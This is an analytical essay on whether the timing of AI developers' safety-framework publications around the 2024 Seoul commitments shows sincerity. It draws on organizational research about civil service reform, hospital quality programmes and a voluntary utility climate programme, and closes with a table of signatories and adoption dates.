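# Early and Late Adopters of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: What the Timing of Adoption Shows About Sincerity

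## The Seoul deadline and the question of sincerity

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do when those risks reach set levels. Developers began publishing these policies in September 2023, without any outside obligation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed with the British and South Korean governments to each publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

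Three developers already had frameworks when the others made that promise, and a larger group published only as the deadline arrived. Research on how policies spread between organizations suggests that early adopters tend to have a problem the policy solves, while late adopters tend to want the standing that comes with having it. If AI developers behave the same way, the date on a framework could help readers judge how far to trust its promises. That would be useful because people outside the companies can read the frameworks but see very little of the work behind them.

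### What a safety framework contains

METR, the research non-profit that introduced the concept of these frameworks in 2023, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ considerably, but most cover the same ground. They name risk domains, the kinds of severe harm the developer will watch for, most commonly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Within a domain, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards include security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get out of the model once it is in service. Governance provisions cover who inside the company judges whether a model has reached a threshold, what oversight outsiders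 have, and how the company may change the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links each threshold to a response. According to the passage that METR quotes, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant technical training, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at this level until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. The next level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development, even if the company plans no release. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to do so.

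METR finds capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frontier safety frameworks it lists, and a condition for halting development in only eight.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain with examples how they chose those thresholds. They had to describe the safeguards that would keep risk below the thresholds and the steps they would take if a model met or exceeded one. If no safeguards could keep risk below the thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". By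 the Paris summit, each company was to publish a framework showing how it had done this.

The companies kept a good deal of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from home governments "as appropriate", and can base them on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a company whose models trail the leaders could publish a framework that covers none of its current models.

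The signatories described the commitments as voluntary and named no inspector or penalty. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. If he was right, a company that broke its word risked mainly its reputation. Companies had no legal duty until after the Paris deadline, when California's Senate Bill 53 required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

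Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to publish frameworks, all before the Seoul summit. Two interim adopters, the coding-model developer Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver, published between the summit and the weeks before the deadline. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia published around February 2025 and count as deadline adopters. As of December 2025, METR listed no framework from six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

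### Legitimacy and decoupling

A company that faces no penalty may still want legitimacy, which means being accepted by governments, peers and the public as an organization that does what such organizations should do. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt the policies, departments and programmes that their society regards as proper, and that doing so improves their chances of survival whether or not the policies work. In one of their examples, a company needs workplace safety rules and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them.

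Adoption is substantive when it changes what the organization does, and symbolic when the organization adopts a formal policy but changes little or nothing about what it does. Meyer and Rowan thought that symbolic adopters would drift towards decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and practice. They reasoned that general rules fit particular tasks badly and are expensive to follow to the letter, but that an organization would lose legitimacy by dropping them. It therefore keeps the rules officially in place and lets staff work as circumstances require. It also keeps its goals vague, collects little evidence about results, and avoids close inspection, which would put the gap on record.

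The account is easy to apply to AI developers, perhaps too easy. We would expect a decoupled safety framework to have thresholds so loose that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed them, and a review committee without the power to delay a release. But thresholds may also be vague because researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, so a developer that fully intends to act on its thresholds may not know how to state them precisely. A gap between policy and practice in the first year may also close as the company hires people and builds tests, which is why the definition of decoupling requires the gap to last.

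### Motive, intention and compliance

People who call a company's adoption of a safety framework insincere may mean that it published the framework to win approval rather than to solve a safety problem, that it published without intending to keep its promises, or simply that it didn't keep them. People arguing about corporate safety promises often switch between these charges about motive, intention and compliance, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

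A developer's motive for adopting a safety framework does not determine whether it will comply, as two imaginary cases show. In the first, a software company that sells AI to government agencies publishes a framework only because purchasing officers have begun to ask whether it has one. Its lawyers then worry that a customer will ask to see the test results, so they make sure that staff run every promised test on time. The company adopted the framework for legitimacy, but it complies. In the second, the founders of a research laboratory are truly afraid of engineered pandemics, and they write a demanding policy that requires certain security measures to be in place before their models reach a threshold. The models improve faster than the security team can hire. When a competitor announces a release, the laboratory ships its own model with the security work half done, breaking a promise it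 had made from conviction.

Intention is the hardest of the three to establish, partly because people within a company can have different intentions. The staff who draft a framework may fully intend the company to follow it, while the executives who control the release date regard it as guidance. Those executives may leave, or change their view as competition increases. Even adoption for show need not involve bad faith. Meyer and Rowan argued that the confidence people build up around ceremonial policies is "in no way fraudulent", since staff who publicly commit to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

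Publication dates give outsiders some evidence of motive but almost none of compliance. Stated reasons are also evidence of motive, but a company seeking legitimacy would naturally cite safety, so a sincere and an opportunistic adopter may issue the same press statement. Outsiders can judge compliance only where a company discloses enough and its promise has already required it to act. A promise to run tests before each release requires action often, but a promise to halt above a threshold requires none until a model reaches it, so a developer with weak models can keep that promise for years without effort.

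### The two-stage model and what it predicts

The two-stage model holds that organizations adopt a practice early to meet their own needs and late to appear legitimate. In *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker (1994) describe a few organizations with similar problems devising a new arrangement, more or less independently and in varying forms. "Champions" then take it up, define a problem that many organizations share and present the arrangement as the answer. As it spreads, the adopters become so mixed that an organization's own characteristics are a poor guide to whether it will adopt, and the versions grow more alike. The model originated in the study of how civil service rules spread among American cities, and a similar pattern appears in *Customization Or Conformity?*, a study of quality-management programmes in more than 2,700 US hospitals. Safety frameworks have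 a comparable history, with METR and the British government in something like the champion's role.

Any conclusion about motive drawn from this pattern is an inference. As Staw and Epstein (2000) report, technical factors become weaker predictors of adoption over time, and most theorists in this tradition have concluded that late adopters act for legitimacy. But a late adopter may have a need that the researchers did not measure, or it may have waited to see how the policy worked for others. Tolbert and Zucker themselves allow for the second possibility. They argue that each new adoption gives the remaining organizations an easy way to test the idea, and that these organizations may reasonably conclude that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An organization that copies a policy because it seems to work can therefore adopt it on the same date as one that copies it to look respectable.

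The Seoul deadline also makes it harder to judge sincerity from the timing of adoption. Tolbert and Zucker say that their analysis applies best where decision makers have considerable freedom over whether to adopt. Companies that had promised two governments they would act by a set date had less of that freedom, even without a penalty for missing it. A framework published in February 2025 may show only that the company met the deadline. For such a company, the decision that needs explaining is signing the commitments in May 2024, and the first three adopters signed on the same day.

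With those reservations, the model yields three predictions about AI developers. The first is that deadline adopters should have had less technical need for a framework than the first three adopters, either because their models were further from dangerous capabilities or because their businesses were less exposed to severe misuse. Since late adopters are supposed to be a mixed group, one deadline adopter with a leading model would not refute this prediction, but several would seriously weaken it, because there are only seven deadline adopters.

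Their texts should also follow a common pattern more closely and be less fitted to each company's own models. Similar headings are weak evidence of this, because the Seoul commitments set the topics every signatory had to cover. It is more informative to check whether a company worked out thresholds for its own systems or borrowed someone else's wording. Departures from the pattern are also hard to interpret. METR notes that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasize risks in particular domains over catastrophic ones. That could be a sensible response to what these companies sell, or a way to meet the deadline without taking on the hard part of the promise.

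The remaining prediction is that late adopters will follow through less, running fewer of the promised tests, reporting in less detail and retreating more when a promise becomes burdensome. The two-stage model alone does not imply this, because it concerns only the reasons for adopting. The prediction also needs the premise that organizations which adopt policies for legitimacy decouple them from their work, and Tolbert and Zucker doubt that premise. They argue that a new policy takes money and effort, so decision makers will rarely adopt one that they believe to be useless. They also question why a purely symbolic policy would continue to impress anybody if everyone knows that such policies change nothing. In 1994 they could find no good evidence on how often organizations decouple their policies from their work. The premise therefore needs testing on AI developers as much as the prediction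 does.

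## The original studies: civil service reform and hospital quality programmes

In the 1880s, the party that won an American city election commonly rewarded its supporters with municipal jobs. Civil service reform replaced this with hiring by examination and protected employees from dismissal when another party took over. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), which introduced the two-stage model, Tolbert and Zucker studied how the reform spread among cities between 1880 and 1935.

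### How the predictors lost their power

Tolbert and Zucker studied cities' formal adoption of civil service procedures. They tested whether characteristics of the city itself, such as its size and its share of immigrants, could explain adoption. These characteristics served as measures of need because a larger city had more jobs to fill, and reformers, who were often native-born and middle class, wanted to break party organizations that drew much of their support from immigrants. If such characteristics predicted adoption, cities were probably responding to their own local conditions.

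The study then divided the half-century into periods and tested how well the characteristics predicted adoption in each. Where cities were free to choose, the characteristics predicted early adoption, up to about 1915, but not later adoption.

As an invented example of such a result, suppose that 50 large and 50 small cities all start without the reform. In the first period, 20 of the large cities and 5 of the small ones adopt it, which is 40 per cent against 10 per cent, so size is a good predictor of adoption. In the second period, 10 of the 30 remaining large cities and 15 of the 45 remaining small ones adopt it. That is a third of each group, so size no longer predicts which of the remaining cities adopt.

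Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted the reform to solve particular problems in their administrations, and that the later ones adopted it because people had come to expect it of any properly run city.

This interpretation is reached by elimination, but other things could have weakened the predictors. The cities with the greatest need may have adopted first, leaving cities too similar for any characteristic to separate them. Or the need may have changed. A small city that doubled its payroll in the 1920s might have wanted orderly hiring for practical reasons unrelated to immigration or party politics.

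Falling costs are not a very convincing alternative explanation. Late adopters could copy rules that other cities had already drafted, which would have made the reform worthwhile for cities with only a modest need. But we would still expect the neediest of the remaining cities to adopt first, so cities' characteristics should have kept some predictive power unless costs fell very quickly.

It also matters whose need the early adopters were meeting. Civil service reform solved a problem for middle-class reformers but created one for the party in office. Anzia and Trounstine's *Civil Service Adoption in America* adds that city employees wanted job security and pushed for civil service rules where they could organize. So even early adoption could reflect the strength of one faction more than a problem the whole city shared. A company's safety framework may likewise meet a need felt by its safety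 researchers, its lawyers or the people who deal with governments, and an early adoption date does not show which.

Tolbert and Zucker count a city as an adopter if it had civil service procedures, but a city could hold examinations and still hire the mayor's friends. Powell, in *Networks and Institutions*, objects that much research in this tradition treats the spread of a practice as evidence that it had become established. Tolbert and Zucker's dates are good evidence of spread, but they don't show whether early adopters followed their rules more faithfully than late ones, which is what a reader of safety frameworks would most like to know.

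### Where the state required the reform

Tolbert and Zucker's other main result gets less attention, although it may matter more for AI developers. In states that required their cities to adopt civil service procedures, the reform spread rapidly and directly from the state to the cities, without the gradual shift from local need to general legitimacy. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that adoption depends heavily on how far a measure has become institutionalized, which can happen by law as well as by slow acceptance.

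The same adoption date can therefore mean different things in different places. Two cities might adopt the reform in the same year, though only one is in a state that requires it. That city's date mostly reflects when the state legislature acted, while the other's is evidence about the city itself or about what people expected of cities at the time. A researcher who pooled the two groups could mistake a cluster of cities complying with the law for a wave of imitation, or count an indifferent city as an eager early adopter because its state acted early.

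The Seoul deadline falls between these cases. Like a state requirement, it set one date and one list of topics for everyone, but the companies had chosen to accept it and faced no penalty for missing it.

The promise seems to have strongly influenced when companies published a framework, but had less influence on whether they did. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework when they signed, only seven had published one by December 2025, according to METR's list. A legal requirement should have produced a much stronger response, but the bunching of publications around February 2025 is hard to explain without the deadline.

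If so, a framework published in February 2025 is more like a civil service reform in a state that required it than one a city adopted freely in 1925. The thirteen companies do differ in whether they published a framework at all. If those with the most capable models published and the others did not, need would be a plausible explanation even though the deadline adopters were late. If capability made no difference, the case for legitimacy would be stronger, but only because need would be less plausible.

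Any such test will be crude. Tolbert and Zucker could watch a relationship weaken across many cities over several decades, but there are far fewer companies than cities, and only 17 months passed between the first safety framework and the Paris deadline.

California's Senate Bill 53 is much closer to the states' requirements, so the date when a company publishes its first framework under that law will be very weak evidence of the company's motives.

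### Conformity in hospital quality programmes

Tolbert and Zucker treated every adoption as the same event, although organizations can adopt a practice under the same name and implement it quite differently. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell examined these differences in *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997), using survey and archival data on hospitals.

The hospital research examined total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance that began in manufacturing. Alexander (2006) describes the reasoning for using it in services, which goes back to the quality expert Joseph Juran. A service, like a manufactured product, comes out of a process that people can analyse with statistics. An organization finds out what its customers require, turns those requirements into routines and standards for its staff, and then monitors the routines. A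 hospital might track how long patients wait for test results and change the steps that cause the delays. Since a programme consists of many separate practices, a hospital can adopt the usual set or choose and adapt practices to suit its own problems.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell called these two approaches conformity and customization. A hospital conformed to the extent that its quality practices matched the normative pattern, the one other adopting hospitals had introduced. They predicted that the later a hospital adopted the programme, the more closely it would conform, and their results supported this. Early adopters customized the programme, while later ones tended to take it in its standard form.

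The norm in this definition is whatever other hospitals did, which need not be the best version of the programme or one that any expert recommended. A high conformity score therefore does not directly measure quality. It also does not show that a hospital copied others, because two hospitals with similar patients and problems might choose the same practices independently.

The choice of norm matters when applying the idea to safety frameworks. If the norm is the average of all twelve frameworks on METR's list, the seven deadline adopters supply more than half of it, so they would look conformist partly because they are being compared with themselves. A fairer test would compare each company's text with the frameworks already public when it was writing. Even then, the first adopters have an advantage because they had no existing pattern to conform to.

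### Network ties

Westphal and colleagues also studied how hospitals influenced one another through two kinds of tie, alliances with other hospitals and membership of a hospital system. They expected the effect of these ties to reverse over time, whereas research on networks had tended to assume that it stayed the same. Having more partners with quality programmes should make an early adopter conform less and a late adopter conform more.

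The idea makes sense if hospitals learn different things from their partners at different times. Early on, a hospital's partners are still experimenting, and it can learn from them how to fit the methods to its own wards. Later, when a standard version exists, it mainly learns from them what a respectable programme looks like. The results were consistent with this, and the paper concludes that institutional pressure changes how networks shape what organizations adopt.

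AI developers also have ties to one another. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Both investors were deadline adopters, while their partners were among the first three adopters. If the hospital result also holds for AI developers, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks should stay closer to the existing pattern than those of deadline adopters with no such partner. Even if they do, the reason would remain uncertain, because both companies sell access to their partners' models, and developers handling the same models may sensibly want similar thresholds and safeguards.

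### Efficiency and legitimacy

Westphal and colleagues expected hospitals that conformed more closely to the standard quality programme to have more legitimacy and less efficiency. They reported that early adopters customized their programmes to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form.

Bodies that accredit American hospitals, and others that review care for the Medicare insurance programme, encouraged hospitals to use quality improvement methods. A hospital could gain legitimacy with them by showing that it had a recognizable programme. It could reasonably decide that their approval was worth more than the savings from a programme designed for its own problems, particularly if it had no specialist who could design one.

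The efficiency result needs more caution, partly because service outcomes are hard to measure. Nine years later, Alexander judged that the effectiveness of quality improvement in hospitals had yet to be documented, especially for organizational performance. Some of the gains may also come from good management rather than customization, because tailoring a programme takes capable managers, and hospitals that have them may be more efficient whatever programme they run.

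Both results are about the consequences of adoption, and it is easy to infer motives from them without noticing. Westphal and colleagues measured each hospital's practices, when it adopted them, its connections to other hospitals, and its later efficiency and legitimacy. They did not observe why managers adopted the practices. A hospital may have gained legitimacy from a standard programme that its managers chose simply because they thought it was the best one available.

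Adopting the standard programme is poor evidence that a hospital was insincere. Standard procedures are often good, and staff who move between hospitals can follow them without relearning everything. A hospital that adopts the standard programme might also carry out every part of it. Hospitals often struggled to implement quality improvement after deciding to adopt it, so a gap between programme and practice might come from difficulty, whichever version they chose.

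An organization that customizes a programme may adapt it to its convenience as well as its needs. An AI developer could write a framework closely fitted to its own models and products that includes no condition for halting development. Another could borrow OpenAI's thresholds almost word for word and then keep to them when a release is at stake. By the hospital study's measure, the first developer would count as customizing and the second as conforming, although the second would be the safer company.

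Gains are also much harder to define for an AI developer than for a hospital, whose efficiency can be measured from its accounts and patient records. A safety framework is supposed to prevent rare and severe harms, and when no such harm occurs, outsiders can't easily tell whether the framework prevented it or the danger was never there. Researchers could repeat the hospital study's analysis of conformity on frameworks, but to repeat its analysis of efficiency they would need a substitute measure. The most practical one is whether the developer carried out the tests and safeguards it had promised.

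## Later studies that test or qualify the finding

In their 1983 study, Tolbert and Zucker inferred a wish for legitimacy because other predictors failed, but they could not test that inference. Staw and Epstein cite the sociologist Richard Scott's remark that most evidence of this kind is indirect and shows the absence of technical motives more than the presence of institutional ones.

### What else can make a predictor fail

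Even if every organization adopts out of need, a predictor of adoption can stop working once the neediest have adopted. Suppose there are 100 large and 100 small organizations, and each adopts a policy only when it has the problem the policy solves. At the start, 80 of the large ones and 20 of the small ones have the problem and adopt, so size strongly predicts adoption. Over the next few years, one in ten of the rest develops the problem regardless of size, so 2 of the remaining 20 large organizations and 8 of the remaining 80 small ones adopt. The rate is now 10 per cent in both groups, and size no longer predicts adoption. Tolbert and Zucker interpret this pattern as a shift toward adopting for legitimacy, but in this example all ten late adopters had the problem.

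Small numbers further weaken the inference. If 3 large and 7 small organizations had adopted in the second period, the rates would have been 15 and about 9 per cent, a difference that no standard test would find significant. A finding that size had no significant effect on late adoption may therefore mean either that the effect had disappeared or that there were too few late adopters to detect it. This problem is severe for any comparison among AI developers, because only seven were deadline adopters.

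Falling costs don't convincingly explain the spread of civil service reform, but they are a more plausible explanation for the spread of safety frameworks, because a framework is a document that companies can copy. A company's lawyers can adapt a published framework in a few weeks, but complying with it costs just as much as before, because they can't copy a testing team or a secure data centre. A company that borrowed a framework in good faith could therefore end up with a gap between policy and practice, even if it never sought anybody's approval.

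A late adopter may also have been waiting for evidence. In principle, researchers can distinguish organizations that learn from others from those seeking approval, because only the first group has reason to hold back if early results are bad. This test requires a policy with visible results, so safety frameworks are a poor candidate. By early 2025 a company could see how much work a framework involved and how governments and the press received it, but not whether it prevented harm. A company that adopts a framework after learning that others were well received is also hard to distinguish from one seeking approval.

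Organizations may sometimes copy a practice without evidence that it works and without seeking approval. Staw and Epstein draw on the organization theorists March and Olsen, who argued that when people understand a technology poorly and the solutions are unclear, copying others can be an easy way to find something useful. Developers deciding how much biological knowledge makes a model dangerous are in roughly that position.

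### Asking hospitals for their reasons

Earlier researchers inferred hospitals' reasons for adopting quality management from the date of adoption. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, used survey answers in which American hospitals gave their own reasons. They found that hospitals that cared about appearing legitimate to outsiders commonly hoped to perform better as well. On a simple reading of the two-stage model, the wish for legitimacy should replace the wish for better performance as a practice spreads.

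They found instead that early adopters tended to see the programme as an opportunity to improve their performance or standing, while later adopters more often responded to a threat, such as falling behind other hospitals. Implementation was also more extensive in hospitals that had seen an opportunity than in those guarding against a loss.

If that holds for other organizations, late adopters may do less on average, but wanting legitimacy does not distinguish them from early adopters. An AI developer that hopes its framework will impress governments might carry it out thoroughly because it expects to gain from being known as careful. Another might publish a framework mainly to avoid criticism and do only the minimum needed for that. Both want approval, so a reader who asked only whether a company was seeking legitimacy would group them together.

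An administrator answering a survey about a past decision may recall better reasons than the hospital had at the time, particularly if the programme later went well. That would tend to strengthen the apparent link between good motives and thorough implementation. Even so, the study is a more direct test of the motive claim than adoption dates are.

### Reputation without better performance

If late adopters are seeking legitimacy, there must be some to gain. Staw and Epstein counted only two earlier studies that had measured it directly, the 1997 hospital study and one of Minnesota banks. They pointed out that both concerned heavily regulated industries, where organizations have little choice but to follow accepted practice. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, they studied 100 of the largest US industrial corporations, from 25 industries.

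They searched newspapers and magazines for articles linking each company with three fashionable techniques: quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment. They then measured how much of this coverage each company received for its size, and what share of the company's total coverage these articles made up. To measure actual practice, they used other researchers' interviews with managers, which identified 36 of the 100 companies as having seriously implemented total quality management.

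The techniques did not improve financial performance, which Staw and Epstein measured by returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies whose press coverage focused most on the techniques did slightly worse the following year. Once the analysis controlled for earlier performance, neither press coverage nor actual implementation had a detectable effect over three, four or five years.

Staw and Epstein found that companies that had implemented quality management did gain in reputation. They used *Fortune* magazine's annual survey, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Between 1991 and 1995, these companies gained about 0.35 points in overall reputation compared with otherwise similar companies, a moderate gain given the standard deviation of 0.88 across companies. Press coverage of the techniques predicted a further gain beyond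 that from implementation, so companies got some credit simply for being known to use them. This result is firmer for the amount of coverage than for the share of coverage, where the results for two of the three starting years would fail a conventional two-tailed test.

Coverage of the techniques also predicted later increases in chief executives' salary and bonus, but it had no effect on long-term pay such as stock options. The companies' financial performance did little to predict their chief executives' pay.

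These results show that there is a reward for looking up to date, even when the practice brings no measurable gain. They are weaker evidence about motive, because managers may have received credit they had not sought for programmes they expected to work. Staw and Epstein also did not compare early with late adopters, so their study cannot show whether the reward attracted latecomers in particular. Companies that carried out the programmes gained in reputation too, so a better reputation after adoption is not evidence that the adoption was symbolic.

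The interview data also give a rough idea of how common decoupling is, a question that Tolbert and Zucker had left open. The interviewers began with 207 firms that appeared, from annual reports, award records and similar sources, to have quality programmes. While arranging interviews, they found that 17 had none, and another 14 declined to take part. They interviewed the remaining 176 and judged the efforts of 53 inadequate. So of the 193 firms whose practice they could assess, 70, or 36 per cent, had an inadequate programme or none. Some of the 53 may have been struggling rather than pretending, but the figure suggests that a public association with a practice is often misleading, though more often roughly accurate.

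### Early and late joiners of a voluntary climate programme

The closest parallel to the Seoul commitments is the Climate Challenge programme, which the US Department of Energy and the electric utility industry's trade bodies set up in 1994. Utilities that joined volunteered to limit their greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared utilities that joined early, joined late or stayed out.

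Like the companies in Seoul, the utilities largely defined their own commitments. Each set a target, reported every year and discussed its progress with the department. The department did not penalise utilities that missed their targets, and any utility could leave at any time. The industry also had a political reason to take part. The Clinton administration was considering tradable emission permits, and the department said on the programme's website that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

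Early joiners in the study were the utilities that helped negotiate the programme and signed at a March 1995 ceremony involving Vice President Al Gore. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998. The sample was 132 large investor-owned utilities, which generated 61 per cent of US utilities' electricity from 1995 to 2000.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho worked in two steps, because utilities that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, given its circumstances. They then used those probabilities to explain how much carbon dioxide each utility emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity between 1996 and 2000. The table gives their estimates of how joiners' emissions differed from those of utilities that stayed out, in tons per megawatt-hour.

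| Group | Utilities in sample | Difference from non-joiners | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |
| All joiners | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |

Early joiners had significantly lower emission rates than non-joiners, but late joiners did not. The programme made no significant difference for joiners as a whole. Delmas and Montes-Sancho concluded that early joiners cooperated substantively and late joiners only symbolically, which matches the third prediction drawn from the two-stage model.

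The study had only 21 late joiners, and a significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not by themselves show that the groups differ. However, the gap of 0.68 between the two estimates is about 2.4 times its standard error, assuming the estimates are independent, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

The size of the effect is much harder to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate that a utility at the 1996 national average of 0.69 tons would emit 0.204 tons in 2000 if it joined early. That is a fall of about 70 per cent, although they describe it as 14.1 per cent. The larger figure comes from comparing a utility that was certain to join early with one that was certain to stay out, and real utilities mostly lay in between.

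The equations also explain each utility's emission rate in a given year without including its rate before the programme. A utility that was already cleaner in 1994 could therefore look like one that had cut its emissions after joining. Early joiners had spent more on air pollution controls beforehand. The analysis allows for that spending and for how much each utility relied on fossil fuel, but these may not capture everything that made some utilities cleaner from the start. The results are stronger evidence that early joiners had lower emissions than they are that joining early reduced those emissions.

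### Political pressure on the early joiners

The two-stage model fits the utilities' emissions better than it fits their circumstances. If early adopters act on their own needs and late ones on outside expectations, outside pressure should have been stronger on the late joiners, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that it was stronger on the early ones.

One of their measures of pressure was the voting record of a state's members of Congress, as scored from 0 to 100 by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. With each additional ten points, the odds that a utility joined early rather than late rose by about a fifth. Those odds more than tripled for utilities among the four largest sellers in one of a state's electricity markets, and roughly doubled for members of the industry's main trade association. Early joiners also spent more on dealings with their regulators. Neither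 the voting scores nor the regulatory spending distinguished late joiners from utilities that never joined.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue, with good reason, that early adopters also respond to social pressure. A utility could cut its emissions without signing anything, so the benefits of cleaner generation cannot explain why it signed. Similarly, a developer worried about what its models can do could test them and protect their weights without publishing a safety framework. A published framework is therefore always partly addressed to outsiders, however early it appears.

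Early joiners may have followed through because of this pressure. Regulators and campaigners were more likely to check on prominent utilities in states with strong environmental politics. The utilities that had designed the programme also needed results to persuade the government that voluntary action was enough. The department had suggested that recorded cuts might count towards future legal requirements, which gave utilities with real reductions a reason to record them early. These motives are mostly strategic, but they seem to have been compatible with substantive cooperation.

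The motives of late joiners are harder to judge. They had spent less on pollution controls than the early joiners, and even less than the utilities that stayed out. Some probably wanted to benefit from the programme's good reputation. Nine months after the main signing, a non-profit put one utility, Virginia Power, on its list of the country's worst polluters, partly for failing to join. Delmas and Montes-Sancho also suggest that latecomers felt free to do little because the programme was already a success. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had promised cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had pledged in 1992. The programme's success can't be the whole explanation, because 7 of the 18 late agreements date from 1995, before the announcement.

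Difficulty may explain some of the rest. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that the first steps in reducing emissions usually require the most investment and the largest changes in procedure, and that the late joiners had yet to take them. A late joiner could sign fully intending to act and still have made little progress by 2000. A developer that begins testing for dangerous capabilities only after promising to publish a framework would be in a similar position.

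The parallel with Seoul is limited because, under the study's definition, all sixteen companies that signed there joined early, including those that published nothing until February 2025. A closer comparison would be between utilities that signed together in March 1995 and then cut their emissions at different speeds, but the study does not report that comparison.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite another study with results similar to theirs. It found that the first firms to adopt ISO 9000, an international quality management standard, performed better than the second wave. The researchers attributed this to the second wave having adopted under outside pressure. Together with the utilities study, this suggests that early adopters often perform better, but the two studies disagree about whether outside pressure makes performance worse.

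### When a symbolic policy becomes real

All these studies follow organizations for only a few years, and a policy that has little effect at first may have more later. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to last, but later researchers described two ways the gap between policy and practice can close or become hidden.

Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, examined how American employers responded to the federal laws of the 1960s and 1970s on job discrimination, workplace safety and employee benefits. The laws were broad and often unclear about what employers had to do, so employers set up specialist offices to show that they were making an effort, much as a company might set up a committee to oversee its safety framework. In time, personnel managers came to justify the offices as a more efficient way of using staff and stopped citing the legal pressure that had led to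 them.

Anyone judging AI developers by the reasons they give needs to know when those reasons were recorded. A company might publish a framework because it had promised two governments that it would, and three years later its safety staff might sincerely describe the framework as good engineering practice. The later account would be a poor guide to why the company adopted the framework, but it might accurately reflect how the company now regards it, which probably matters more for whether the company keeps to it.

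Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed a single government agency in a post-communist country as it moved from symbolic to substantive adoption of a rule-based budgeting method. The agency had formally adopted the method, but officials who disliked it went on allocating money as they had before. To keep up the appearance of using the method, the agency hired people who understood it. These new staff believed in the method, and as they grew in number and influence, the agency began to use it to allocate its budget.

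This evidence comes from one agency, and the outcome depended on the newcomers gaining enough influence to change how decisions were made. If the older officials had kept control of promotions, the specialists might have stayed in a back office producing documents. The mechanism is plausible for AI developers because a safety framework requires people to run evaluations, write reports and advise on whether a model has reached a threshold. A company that adopts a framework for appearances may recruit people who care about it more than the executives who approved it did. Whether those people change the company depends on whether they stay and what authority they have when a test result threatens a release date.

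## When firms published, what they needed and what reasons they gave

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Sixteen did so at the summit on 21 May 2024, and the British government added Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI to its list on 7 February 2025. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) pointed out. By then Anthropic's framework was almost seventeen months old, and some signatories never produced one.

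In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date where the exact day is unclear.

| Company | Signed | First framework | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 May 2024 | 19 September 2023 | First three |
| OpenAI | 21 May 2024 | 18 December 2023 | First three |
| Google DeepMind (Google signed) | 21 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | First three |
| Magic | By 7 February 2025 | July 2024 | Interim adopter |
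| Naver | 21 May 2024 | Between May 2024 and February 2025 | Interim adopter |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| xAI | 21 May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | Deadline adopter |
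| Nvidia | By 7 February 2025 | By March 2025 | Deadline adopter |
| IBM | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
| Inflection AI | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
| Mistral AI | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
| Samsung Electronics | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
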